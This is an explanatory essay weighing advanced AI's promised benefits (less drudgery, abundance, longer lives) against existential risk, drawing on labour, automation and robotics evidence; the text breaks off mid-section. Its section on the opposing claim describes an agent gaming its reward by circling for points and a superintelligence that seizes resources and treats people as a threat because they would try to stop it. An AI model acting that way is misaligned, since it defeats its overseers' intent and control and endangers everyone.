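# The Promise of Advanced AI, from the End of Drudgery to Longer Lives, and How It Is Weighed against Existential Risk

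## What is promised, and what is it weighed against?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most tasks. The companies trying to build it expect it to take over much of the work that people dislike, make societies far richer and cure most diseases. Several of their leaders, and many researchers elsewhere, also think it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. The choice is whether to build it and, in practice, also how fast and with what safeguards. The benefits and the danger come largely from the same ability to do what skilled people do without their help, so it is hard to pursue the benefits without also creating the danger.

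### An old hope

Drudgery is work, paid or unpaid, that people do from need and would gladly give up because it is dull, dirty, dangerous, exhausting or pointless. Aristotle imagined tools that could work by themselves in *Politics*, written around 350 BC. He described a shuttle that wove and a plectrum that played the lyre with no hand to guide them. With such tools, he wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". He argued that Greek households needed slaves because they had no such tools, and he went on to defend slavery as natural for some people.

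In *The Soul of Man*, first published in 1891 as "The Soul of Man under Socialism", Wilde (1900) agreed that civilisation needs slaves and proposed that the slaves should be machines. They would work the coal mines, stoke the steamers, clean the streets and "run messages on wet days". Wilde saw ownership as the obstacle, because a man who owns a machine that does the work of five hundred keeps the produce while the five hundred go hungry.

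In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. People would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Keynes expected "technological unemployment", meaning that machines would displace labour faster than people found new uses for it, but he thought this would be temporary. He worried more about how ordinary people would fill their free time.

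Keynes was right about output but wrong about working hours. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found American output per head on course for the eightfold rise. The full-time working week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and the average kept falling to just under 39 by 1970. The decline then stopped, and the average was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

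Why the decline in working hours stopped matters to anyone who hopes that AI will restart it. One possibility is that work became less unpleasant as clerks, managers and professionals largely replaced farm hands, labourers and domestic servants. Friedman takes this seriously but points out that the shift was well under way long before the 1970s, so it cannot by itself explain an abrupt halt. His main explanation is that income gains were unevenly distributed. Real median family income in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then until 2012, so most families never received the gains that might have let them work shorter weeks.

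Other measures are more favourable to Keynes's prediction. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculated that the hours a person in the UK could expect to spend over a lifetime on leisure and non-market work, which includes housework, rose by 60 per cent between 1931 and 2011. That is more than Keynes would have expected. People live longer and spend far more years in retirement. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours* (2025) finds that yearly working hours worldwide have fallen by about a third since 1800, from some 3,200 to 2,100, and that societies took 35 to 40 per cent of their productivity gains in the form of shorter hours. It attributes a critical role in the decline to unions and working-class parties. If this is right, better machines make a shorter week economically possible, but people still have to campaign or bargain for it.

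### Three promises

Advocates of AI tend to combine three claims: that it will relieve people of unpleasant work, create material abundance, and help people live longer, healthier lives. These claims rest on different evidence, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

Elon Musk expects jobs to become optional within 10 to 20 years, Fortune (2026) reported, and compares having one to growing vegetables in the back garden when the shop sells them. *Master Plan Part IV* (2025), from his company Tesla, would first give "particularly monotonous or dangerous" tasks to Optimus, its humanoid robot. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune that she shares the vision of full automation but doubts the timetable, partly because robots remain expensive and highly specialised.

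In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, which spared households much of the labour of hauling water and washing clothes by hand. They add that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should continue to decide what is worth doing.

The promise of abundance concerns how much people will be able to consume. Musk foresees "no shortage of goods or services" and a "universal high income", though he has not explained how such an income would work. Tesla writes of "the elimination of scarcity". OpenAI writes of "widely-distributed abundance" and concedes that the economic transition may be very difficult. The qualifier "widely-distributed" is important, given how slowly American median incomes grew after 1973. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*,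 likewise describes a world of widespread flourishing but warns that it "is not guaranteed".

The third promise is better health, though the claims vary in ambition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2026 that AI will help to cure cancer and may help to eradicate tropical diseases, as he had argued at length in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, goes further and predicts a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with AI curing major diseases (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). Musk goes further still and treats death as a program that someone could rewrite.

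Hassabis can point to the best evidence. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. But finding a protein's structure is an early step towards making a medicine. In February 2026, the cancer drugs from Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off he set up to build on AlphaFold, had not yet entered clinical trials.

AlphaFold also shows that AI can deliver some of its promised benefits without the others. It is a narrow system that predicts the structures of molecules, so it has helped biologists but cannot do household chores or run a company. A society could gain some of the medical advances while people still have to work, or become much richer without much of the wealth reaching most people.

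### The opposing claim

People who fear extinction from AI usually start by assuming that developers succeed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) outlines a scenario that begins with AI that equals people at most tasks, including AI research. Developers use it to improve AI, each improved system does the next round of research faster, and the loop ends in superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all intellectual tasks. I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

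This would be welcome news if the resulting system reliably did what people meant, but developers cannot guarantee that even for weak systems. Researchers once trained an agent to play a racing game by rewarding it for scoring points, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Getting AI to pursue what its developers intend is called the alignment problem.

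The mistake is harmless in a game but might be fatal with a superintelligence, because a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running and controls more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else and treats people as a threat because it works out that they will try to stop it. It does this without malice, and it probably wins because it is much cleverer than its opponents. In milder versions, people survive but never regain control.

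Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of history's disasters do not qualify because their damage was not permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe because the population and its institutions recovered. A disaster that killed fewer people would qualify if it were followed by a tyranny that nobody could ever remove.

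Expert estimates of how likely this is range from near zero to near certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at the high end, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A large group in the middle considers catastrophe a real possibility. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

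Many who make these promises belong to this middle group. At Davos, Amodei followed his hopes for medicine with a warning of "immense and grave risks". According to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, Musk has put the chance of the good outcome, in which nobody needs a job and everyone has enough, at 80 per cent, and said that in the bad one "we're in deep trouble". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis expects the technology to bring historic benefits "if built and deployed responsibly", and Semafor reported that he wants government oversight and the option of a coordinated slowdown. Jacob Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Mudd's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, he warned that many of those building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade.

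Among the sceptics, the AI researcher Andrew Ng reputedly compared such worries in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades" and would not arrive as a single event. Brookings accepted the logic of the extinction argument but thought the danger was far off, arguing that AI agents in July 2025 were nowhere near as good at AI research as even an ordinary technician.

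That part of the sceptical case now looks weak. Within about six months Amodei was describing engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote code themselves, and in June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. It is still unclear whether AI will improve itself as fast as the argument requires, and whether researchers can solve alignment before it does.

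### Terms for weighing the two

Comparing a cure for cancer with a chance of extinction requires a way to measure both, and most attempts use the same few ideas from economics and philosophy.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a drug gives 95 of every 100 patients ten more years of life but kills the other five, who each lose 40 years, its expected value per patient is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40, or 7.5 years gained. On this measure the drug is worth taking despite the deaths. By the same arithmetic, a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

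Economists compare deaths with income using the value of a statistical life, the amount a society will pay to prevent one expected death. In US regulation it is about $10 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a safety rule that lowers their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. The rule prevents one expected death, and together they would pay $10 million for it.

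Diminishing marginal utility means that each additional unit of income, or of anything else, adds less to welfare than the one before. An extra $1,000 a year can transform the life of a family living on $2,000 but makes no visible difference to one living on $2 million. Keynes had a version of this in mind when he separated absolute needs, which people can satisfy, from the desire to feel superior to others, which may have no limit. This matters for AI because a society ten times richer may be far less than ten times better off, while people killed in a catastrophe would lose everything they had.

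The comparison also depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. Discounting is compound interest in reverse. Keynes estimated that every pound Francis Drake brought home in 1580 from raiding Spanish treasure, growing at 3¼ per cent a year, had become £100,000 by 1930. At that discount rate, a benefit worth £100,000 in 350 years counts for little more than £1 today. Few people object to discounting money this way, but when applied to human lives, the same rate makes a death in the 24th century almost negligible beside a death this year, which many philosophers reject.

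The last distinction concerns whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, matters. On the impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people matters, including those whose existence depends on our choice. If everyone alive today freely decided to have no children and lived a long, contented life, humanity would end, but on a strict person-affecting view nobody would have been harmed. On the impersonal view, this would be among the greatest losses possible, assuming later lives would have been worth living. Extinction by AI would be terrible on both views because it would kill 8 billion people who wanted to go on living, but only on the impersonal view would the loss also include the generations who would never be born.

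## Which unpleasant work could AI take over?

People dislike work for different reasons. A roofer may fall, a sewer worker wades through filth, and a care assistant can injure her back lifting patients. Someone who checks invoices may be bored all day, or suspect that nobody needs the invoices checked. Low status is a separate complaint, because it comes from how other people treat the worker and can persist even if the tasks become more pleasant.

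AI can help with some kinds of unpleasant work more than others. Software that reads and writes can take over much of the boring or pointless work, because so much of it is now done on a computer. Lifting, scrubbing and roofing need robots. Some jobs are unpleasant because employers treat workers with little respect, as can happen to hospital cleaners, and AI won't change that.

### How much drudgery there is

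In *A call for safer and healthier working environments* (2023), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, puts work-related deaths in 2019 at about 2.93 million, nearly 7 per cent of all deaths in the world that year. Disease caused 2.6 million of these deaths, and accidents caused only 330,000. The ILO also counts 395 million non-fatal injuries that year.

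A robot can stand in fumes or go down a mine instead of a person. The ILO and the World Health Organization estimated that in 2016 dust, gases and fumes killed about 450,000 workers and injuries killed 363,000. Working long hours, meaning 55 or more a week, killed the most, almost 745,000. Since no particular dangerous task causes these deaths, AI would prevent them only if people ended up working less, which better machines have not guaranteed in the past.

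A newer ILO estimate, reported in UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment* (2026), links more than 840,000 deaths a year to long hours, job strain, insecurity, bullying and similar pressures. Many of these must be deaths that the older estimate attributed to long hours, so the two figures cannot be added.

Fatal accidents are concentrated in physical work, where office software can do little to prevent them. Of the 3,367 people who died in accidents at work in the EU in 2024, 776 worked in construction, 537 in transport and storage and 466 in manufacturing, according to The Brussels Times' *Workplace deaths rise across EU in 2024 despite fewer non-fatal injuries* (2026).

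Unpaid work is harder to count, but there is an enormous amount of it. The ILO estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care a day, equivalent to two billion people working eight hours each (UN News, *‘Global care crisis’ set to affect 2.3 billion people*). Women and girls spend 2.5 times as many hours on housework and care as men do, according to UN Women's *The Gender Snapshot 2025* (2025). Counting paid and unpaid work together, women work 53 hours a week and men 43, according to the World Inequality Report, cited in Global Government Forum's *Women’s share of labour income ‘barely shifts’ in 35 years*. The ILO also found that care responsibilities kept 708 million women and 40 million men out of the labour force in 2023 (UN DESA, *Unpaid care work prevents 708 million women from participating*).

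Not all housework and childcare is drudgery. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that women living with a child under six spent 2.8 hours a day on childcare as their main activity in 2025, compared with 1.7 for men. Only 1.3 of the women's hours went to physical care such as bathing and feeding. The rest included activities such as reading to the child, which few parents would want to give up. Cooking and gardening are chores to some people and hobbies to others, so time diaries alone don't measure how much of this work is drudgery.

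Ending some of the worst drudgery doesn't require AI. Women and girls spend 250 million hours a day fetching water, according to a UN report described in Down To Earth's *250 million hours a day* (2026), and pipes and taps would end most of that work. Engineers have long known how to build them, but the 2.1 billion people without safely managed drinking water lack money and a government that will spend it on them.

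### What workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence of what workers themselves want. Between January and May 2025, the Stanford University team surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks, such as analysing a loan applicant's accounts, and put the results in a database called WORKBank. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves.

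Workers rated only tasks they knew. They first talked aloud about their job, before considering whether they enjoyed the task and whether they worried about losing their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). This was the main question.

Workers' average answer was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1 per cent of tasks. Their approval was fairly mild, since only 7.1 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more. Workers gave freeing time for more valuable work as a reason in 69 per cent of answers of 3 or higher, repetitiveness in 47 per cent and stress in 26 per cent. They were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks averaged above the midpoint, and one participant wanted help with tedious workflow but "No content creation".

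Shao and colleagues then asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners how well AI could already do each task. Setting the two scores against each other gives four zones:

| | AI can do it | AI cannot yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want to hand it over | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| Workers want to keep it | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

The scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.17 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, so whether workers hate a task is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

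To see where start-ups were putting their effort, the team used a language model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a Californian start-up investor, with the tasks their products might perform. Most of the matches were in software development and business analysis, and 41.0 per cent fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, where workers did not much want automation. The team calls this a critical mismatch, but the figure is weaker evidence of one than it sounds, because the number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the zones and workers were neutral or negative about more than half of the tasks. Start-ups seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than gone against them.

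Many workers also wanted to stay involved. An equal partnership with AI was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations, and for nearly half of all tasks, workers wanted a larger human role than the experts thought necessary.

The capability scores date from early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. This will have moved some tasks from "R&D opportunity" to "green light" and others from "low priority" to "red light". The shift to "red light" is likely to cause resentment. WORKBank also leaves out physical work, which includes most dangerous and dirty tasks.

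### Pointless tasks and enjoyable ones

The anthropologist David Graeber argued that many people hold "bullshit jobs", which even they consider worthless. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to individual tasks, because one job can contain both worthwhile and worthless ones. A nurse in the survey found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording vital signs less so.

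The survey collected 620 ratings from 202 American workers on 171 computer-based tasks. It measured pointlessness with five statements, such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change", and the answers were consistent enough to combine into one score. Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents scored high for pointlessness, while planning fundraising events scored low.

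The more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted AI to do it. Each one-standard-deviation rise in a task's pointlessness score went with a 0.39-point rise, on a five-point scale, in their wish to delegate it. They also expected AI to need less of their help with such tasks, but nobody tested this.

A task can feel pointless and still matter to somebody else. A nurse may find it dull to record vital signs, but the doctor on the night shift depends on that record. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that AI could preserve the useful function while sparing the worker. If a task is useless, the obvious remedy is to stop doing it. AI could make that less likely, because a manager who can get a pointless report for almost nothing has little reason to stop asking for it.

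*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at what people like about the tasks that AI is likely to reach. It has the same numbers of workers and tasks as the study of pointless work, and the two teams overlap, so it probably uses the same survey and isn't independent evidence. Workers answered 33 questions about each task, covering matters such as creativity, freedom and contact with colleagues. The team then had a language model imitate the workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks, and used an index based on AI patents to sort computer-based tasks by whether they are likely to be exposed to AI.

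The tasks exposed to AI scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, while the others scored higher for meeting people face to face, noticing their emotions and building relationships. This runs against the hope that AI will take over the chores and leave people the interesting work.

The evidence for it is thin, however. Ranjit and colleagues treated differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale as meaningful. When they used only the ratings that people had given, the results for happiness and freedom held, but the result for creativity did not. Nor does the study establish that developers target meaningful work. Patents are evidence of what a technology might do, not of what its makers set out to replace, and the team asked the 197 developers it surveyed only what character an AI system should have.

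WORKBank's weak correlation suggests that AI has simply spread to the work that suits it technically, some of which people happen to like.

### Why desk work came first

Oscar Wilde wanted machines to start with mining coal and cleaning streets, but people first used language models for essays, computer code and spreadsheets, for mostly practical reasons.

Physical work is harder to automate than writing or coding, partly because there is less data on it. Developers could train models on the vast amount of text and code already online, but nobody has recorded in comparable detail how hard to press a cloth on a dirty sink, or how a frail patient's weight shifts as she stands up.

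In their review of earlier research, Ranjit and colleagues found that AI tends to reach tasks that people can break into explicit steps, divide up under human direction and check against clear rules or tests. Programming fits this well because a program can be tested, and if it fails, the programmer can try again with little harm done. Mistakes in care work, such as dropping a patient, can do much more harm.

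AI software is also cheaper to copy than a robot. Once a model can draft a contract, millions of people can use it on computers they already own, but a company that has taught one robot to clean a bathroom still has to build, deliver and repair each additional robot.

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer play draughts well than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Evolution has refined animals' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without effort and underestimate how complicated these abilities are. Cleaning is badly paid partly because so many people can do it, but that doesn't make it any easier to build a machine that can.

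The same divide exists in farming. Combines have harvested wheat for generations because a farmer can cut a whole field the same way, but a strawberry picker has to find each ripe fruit among the leaves and detach it without bruising.

### General-purpose robots in late 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are specialised machines in places that engineers have arranged around them. A general-purpose robot would switch between jobs and work among people in buildings designed for people, which is the main argument for giving it a human shape.

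There are far fewer full-size humanoid robots. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025, in a press release republished as LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). It added that most uses were still specialised and often relied on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. It is not clear how many of the 7,000 do ordinary work. The release describes them as intended for commercial use beyond research, but CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) reports that the federation believes most buyers wanted them for developing AI models.

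*Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports a wider count by the market researcher IDC of 18,500 humanoids in 2025 and close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026. About 70 per cent of the 2026 robots went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. That leaves roughly 7,500 for real-world work, a small number for the whole world, though the share doing such work has nearly doubled since 2025.

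These robots do narrow jobs. Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic storage boxes at a warehouse in Georgia. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months. Sellers points out that each deployment covers one task in one controlled area, and that 100,000 boxes is not many for a large distribution centre. Agility reported about 98 per cent accuracy over 25,000 boxes at another customer's sites. If this means that one box in fifty went wrong, a warehouse with staff nearby can tolerate that error rate, but no hospital would accept it for lifting patients.

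Cost is another obstacle. Agility's early customers will pay $100,000 a year for each robot, according to *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026). A full-time cleaner in the United States earns well under half of that, so the robot would have to cover several shifts to compete. It would also have to be safe near people. When the newest Digit meets a safety problem it cannot interpret, it puts down its load and squats. This is sensible in a warehouse aisle but less suitable when the robot is helping someone out of a bath.

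Gartner, another research firm, expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoid robots in full production in manufacturing and supply chains by 2028. It thinks wheeled robots built for one purpose will do better in busy warehouses for now. Purpose-built machines are also ahead on the road. Black notes that autonomous trucks already operate on highways.

Homes are harder for robots than warehouses because each one is different. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in Figure's own trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, robots completed 56 per cent of their attempts at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent. The difference suggests that lack of data was a large part of the problem and that progress could be quick, but a robot that fails at nearly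 half its chores still needs supervision.

Tesla started building its Optimus robot on a production line in the last quarter of 2026. Musk expects to start selling it to other companies around the end of 2027, so most employers who want one for dangerous or repetitive work will have to wait.

### The unpleasant work that AI creates

Building AI itself takes dull and sometimes distressing work. Data labellers draw boxes round cars in photographs, or choose the better of two answers, thousands of times. Content moderators read and watch violent or sexual material so that a platform can remove it or a developer can train a model to reject it.

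In January 2023 *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to help OpenAI build a safety filter for ChatGPT. They worked for the contractor Sama and took home less than $2 an hour, and some described lasting distress. In 2020 Facebook had agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health.

AI can take over part of this work, since models can label simple examples and recognise much prohibited material. People still have to handle the cases that the software can't classify reliably, which may be no easier to look at. Robotics is also creating new repetitive work at data-collection centres like those in IDC's figures, where staff guide robots through everyday movements to produce training data.

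Much labelling is platform work, in which people take small jobs online. The ILO warns that platform workers often have little or no paid sick leave or safety training and feel they must always be available. It also warns that AI can make existing jobs more stressful by adding to workers' mental load and reducing their autonomy and contact with colleagues. Ranjit and colleagues give the example of a marketing specialist who once wrote campaigns and now mostly corrects machine-drafted ones.

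### A hospital cleaner's shift

Hospital cleaning combines most kinds of unpleasantness in one job, and machines can do some parts of it far better than others.

| Task | What is unpleasant about it | What machines can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor floors | Monotony, strain | Most of it; a person does the stairs, corners and clutter |
| Moving linen, waste and supplies | Strain | The long trips; a person usually loads and unloads |
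| Bed rails, tables and switches | Monotony, risk of infection | Very little, because patients and cables are in the way |
| Toilets and showers | Dirt, chemicals, low status | Very little |
| Blood, vomit and other spills | Dirt, danger | Almost nothing |
| Making beds | Strain, monotony | Trials, with frequent failures |
| Disinfecting an empty room | Chemicals | Ultraviolet robots can add a last step after a person has cleaned |
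| Recording finished rooms | Monotony, sometimes pointlessness | Nearly all of it, with ordinary software |

Automation starts with floors, as it did with wheat, because they are flat and vary little from one metre to the next. Floor cleaning is already the main use of professional cleaning robots, according to LiveNews.co.nz, and transport is the largest use of professional service robots overall.

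Suppose a hospital cleaner spends two hours of an eight-hour shift on floors, one hour moving things, and a quarter of an hour on records. If machines took over all of these tasks, the easiest part of her job, they would free three and a quarter hours. The hospital could shorten her shift or let her do the remaining work without rushing. It could also keep the shift at eight hours and give her more rooms. In that case, if toilets and spills used to take two hours of her day, they would now take about 3.4.

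She might not want to give up everything on the list, either. Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton, who study organisations, described in 2001 how some hospital cleaners saw themselves as helping patients to recover, and went out of their way to talk to them and their visitors. Others doing the same job disliked it and did only what it required. A cleaner who sees her work as helping patients might be glad to have a robot clean the corridors, but would object if the hospital sent it to patients' bedsides and left her only the floors to clean.

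## Has automating unpleasant work made workers better off so far?

Whether a hospital cleaner gains from a floor-cleaning robot depends on what the hospital does with the hours the robot frees. When earlier machines took over work in households, factories and offices, many people ended up with lighter or safer work, but few got much more free time, and some lost their jobs or were never hired.

### Appliances and housework

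Between 1920 and 1960, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and stoves that needed no coal spread through American homes. In *Less Work For Mother?*, published in *Invention & Technology*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan compared studies of housewives' time use from before and after the change. Housewives did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week in the early twentieth century, and full-time housewives still did about as much half a century later. The early samples were small, and researchers disagreed about whether taking a child to the playground counted as work, but their results were consistent.

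Laundry took the average housewife 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Washing machines had removed the exhausting part, and nobody who had scrubbed sheets by hand wanted to do it again. But families now washed far more. Men gave up detachable collars, so someone had to wash and iron the whole shirt, and teenagers began changing their underwear every day. By the 1980s a housewife was washing about ten times the weight of laundry that her mother had.

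In *More Work for Mother*, Cowan (1985) argued that household appliances mainly replaced work that men, children and servants used to do. The United States had about one servant for every 11 households in 1910 and one for every 17 in 1920, so many middle-class women were using a new vacuum cleaner to do what a maid had once done with a broom. The washing machine put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business. As families bought cars, shops stopped delivering, and the time spent driving and shopping grew from under two hours a week in the 1920s to about one full working day a week by 1974.

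Medicine did save time. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a mother might spend a month nursing a child with measles, and pneumonia could mean six months of bed rest. When laundry became easier, families wanted more clean clothes, but better medicine gave them no reason to want more nursing. Automation is more likely to free time when people already have as much of the result as they want.

Later estimates show that women's housework did eventually fall. The economist Valerie Ramey calculated in 2009 that American women of working age spent about six fewer hours a week on it in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Men's housework rose by 13 hours a week over the century, and the average for the whole population hardly changed.

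Much of the fall among women came as they took paid jobs. The share of married women in the labour force doubled between 1950 and 1980, from about 25 to 50 per cent, and those with full-time jobs still did some 35 hours of housework a week. Cowan argued in her Invention & Technology article that most of them went out to work because they needed the money, and that appliances merely made the double shift bearable. But Steven Lugauer and other economists concluded from 1960 and 1970 census data that owning appliances had helped married women into paid work, according to the University of Notre Dame. On either account, women exchanged some drudgery for wages and more independence but gained little leisure.

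### Robots, injuries and mental health

Industrial robots have taken over some of the most dangerous factory work, such as welding and heavy lifting. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American commuting zones (areas where most people both live and work) that had different exposure to robots. Its injury records covered about 80,000 workplaces a year from 2005 to 2011.

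An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, a typical difference between zones, reduced annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers, and by 1.75 in manufacturing. Because these are rates per worker, a smaller workforce alone does not explain the drop. The records came mostly from dangerous industries and left out several states, so the effect across the economy may be smaller. According to VoxDev, Luo and colleagues also found that robots made workplaces safer in Chinese cities.

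People's mental health got worse in the same American zones. The same increase in robots raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by 10.5 per cent and the number of days people reported poor mental health by 14.9 per cent, though it had no clear effect on suicide. These figures cover all residents, including those who had never worked in a factory. Gihleb and colleagues suspect the cause was job loss or the fear of it. Earlier research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages in American commuting zones.

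Germany has more robots per worker than the United States. When Gihleb and colleagues followed individual Germans over time, they found that greater exposure to robots reduced disability by 5 per cent and physically demanding work by 4 per cent, with no significant effect on mental health. Robots didn't cause disruptive job losses there. Manufacturing jobs declined mainly because young people started their careers in services instead, while many existing workers retrained.

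This comparison is the best evidence that being relieved of a task and losing a job have different effects. A welder is less likely to be burned whether her factory moves her to a safer post or dismisses her, but if she is dismissed she also loses her income. The German result is disputed, however. Ana Abeliansky and Matthias Beulmann used the same national survey and found that mental health got worse in industries that added robots, because workers felt less secure.

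Workers who keep their jobs may also find them less satisfying. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) combined worker surveys from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on robots in 14 industries across 20 European countries. They found that doubling the number of robots per worker reduced how meaningful people found their work by 0.9 per cent and their sense of autonomy by 1 per cent.

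These effects are small, but the number of robots in the average industry studied rose by 389 per cent between 2005 and 2020, which by the same arithmetic would make work about 3.5 per cent less meaningful. The loss of autonomy was entirely among people doing repetitive tasks, who may have had to work at the robot's pace. Working with computers cancelled out this loss, and Nikolova and colleagues put that down to workers being in control of the machine. People who worked with computers still found their work less meaningful as robots increased.

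### What office workers did with the time

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, saves time on many office tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, with much larger gains for beginners. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often, an improvement in a job that involves dealing with angry people.

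The time savings look smaller outside such studies. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saved at 3 per cent, or about an hour in a 37-hour week.

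Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Two years on, they found no difference and could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. This was true even of daily users. Some users moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but they were too few to raise the average.

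Chatbot users put most of the time they saved back into work. About 85 per cent spent at least part of it on other tasks, and about 30 per cent spent more time on the task the chatbot had sped up. Fewer than 10 per cent took longer breaks or more leisure time.

Chatbots also created new work. About 8 per cent of users whose employers did not promote chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with roughly 17 per cent of those whose employers did. About a third of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking the AI's output or making sure that people used it properly. One in ten teachers who did not use chatbots also had new work, mostly because their pupils used them.

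The Danish records can't show whether work has become more intense, because they don't capture people doing more in the same hours or answering email unpaid in the evening. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, who study organisations at the University of California, Berkeley, describe eight months at an American technology company with about 200 employees. People who used AI worked faster, took on tasks their colleagues used to do and worked during more of the day, often without anyone asking them to.

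That was a single company with no comparison group. A much larger experiment by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025) points the other way. They randomly gave some of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent two hours a week less on email and worked less outside normal hours, with no detectable change in the amount or mix of their other work.

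Both findings may be right. Dillon's team gave the tool to scattered individuals, so their managers and colleagues had little reason to expect more of them. When everyone in a company has AI, a faster pace can become normal, much as weekly clean sheets did. The experiment is stronger evidence about how the tool affects one person, but employers usually give AI to whole departments.

### Fewer openings for the young

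Few workers seem to have lost their jobs to generative AI so far. The clearest warning sign is in the hiring of young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks language models could do or speed up.

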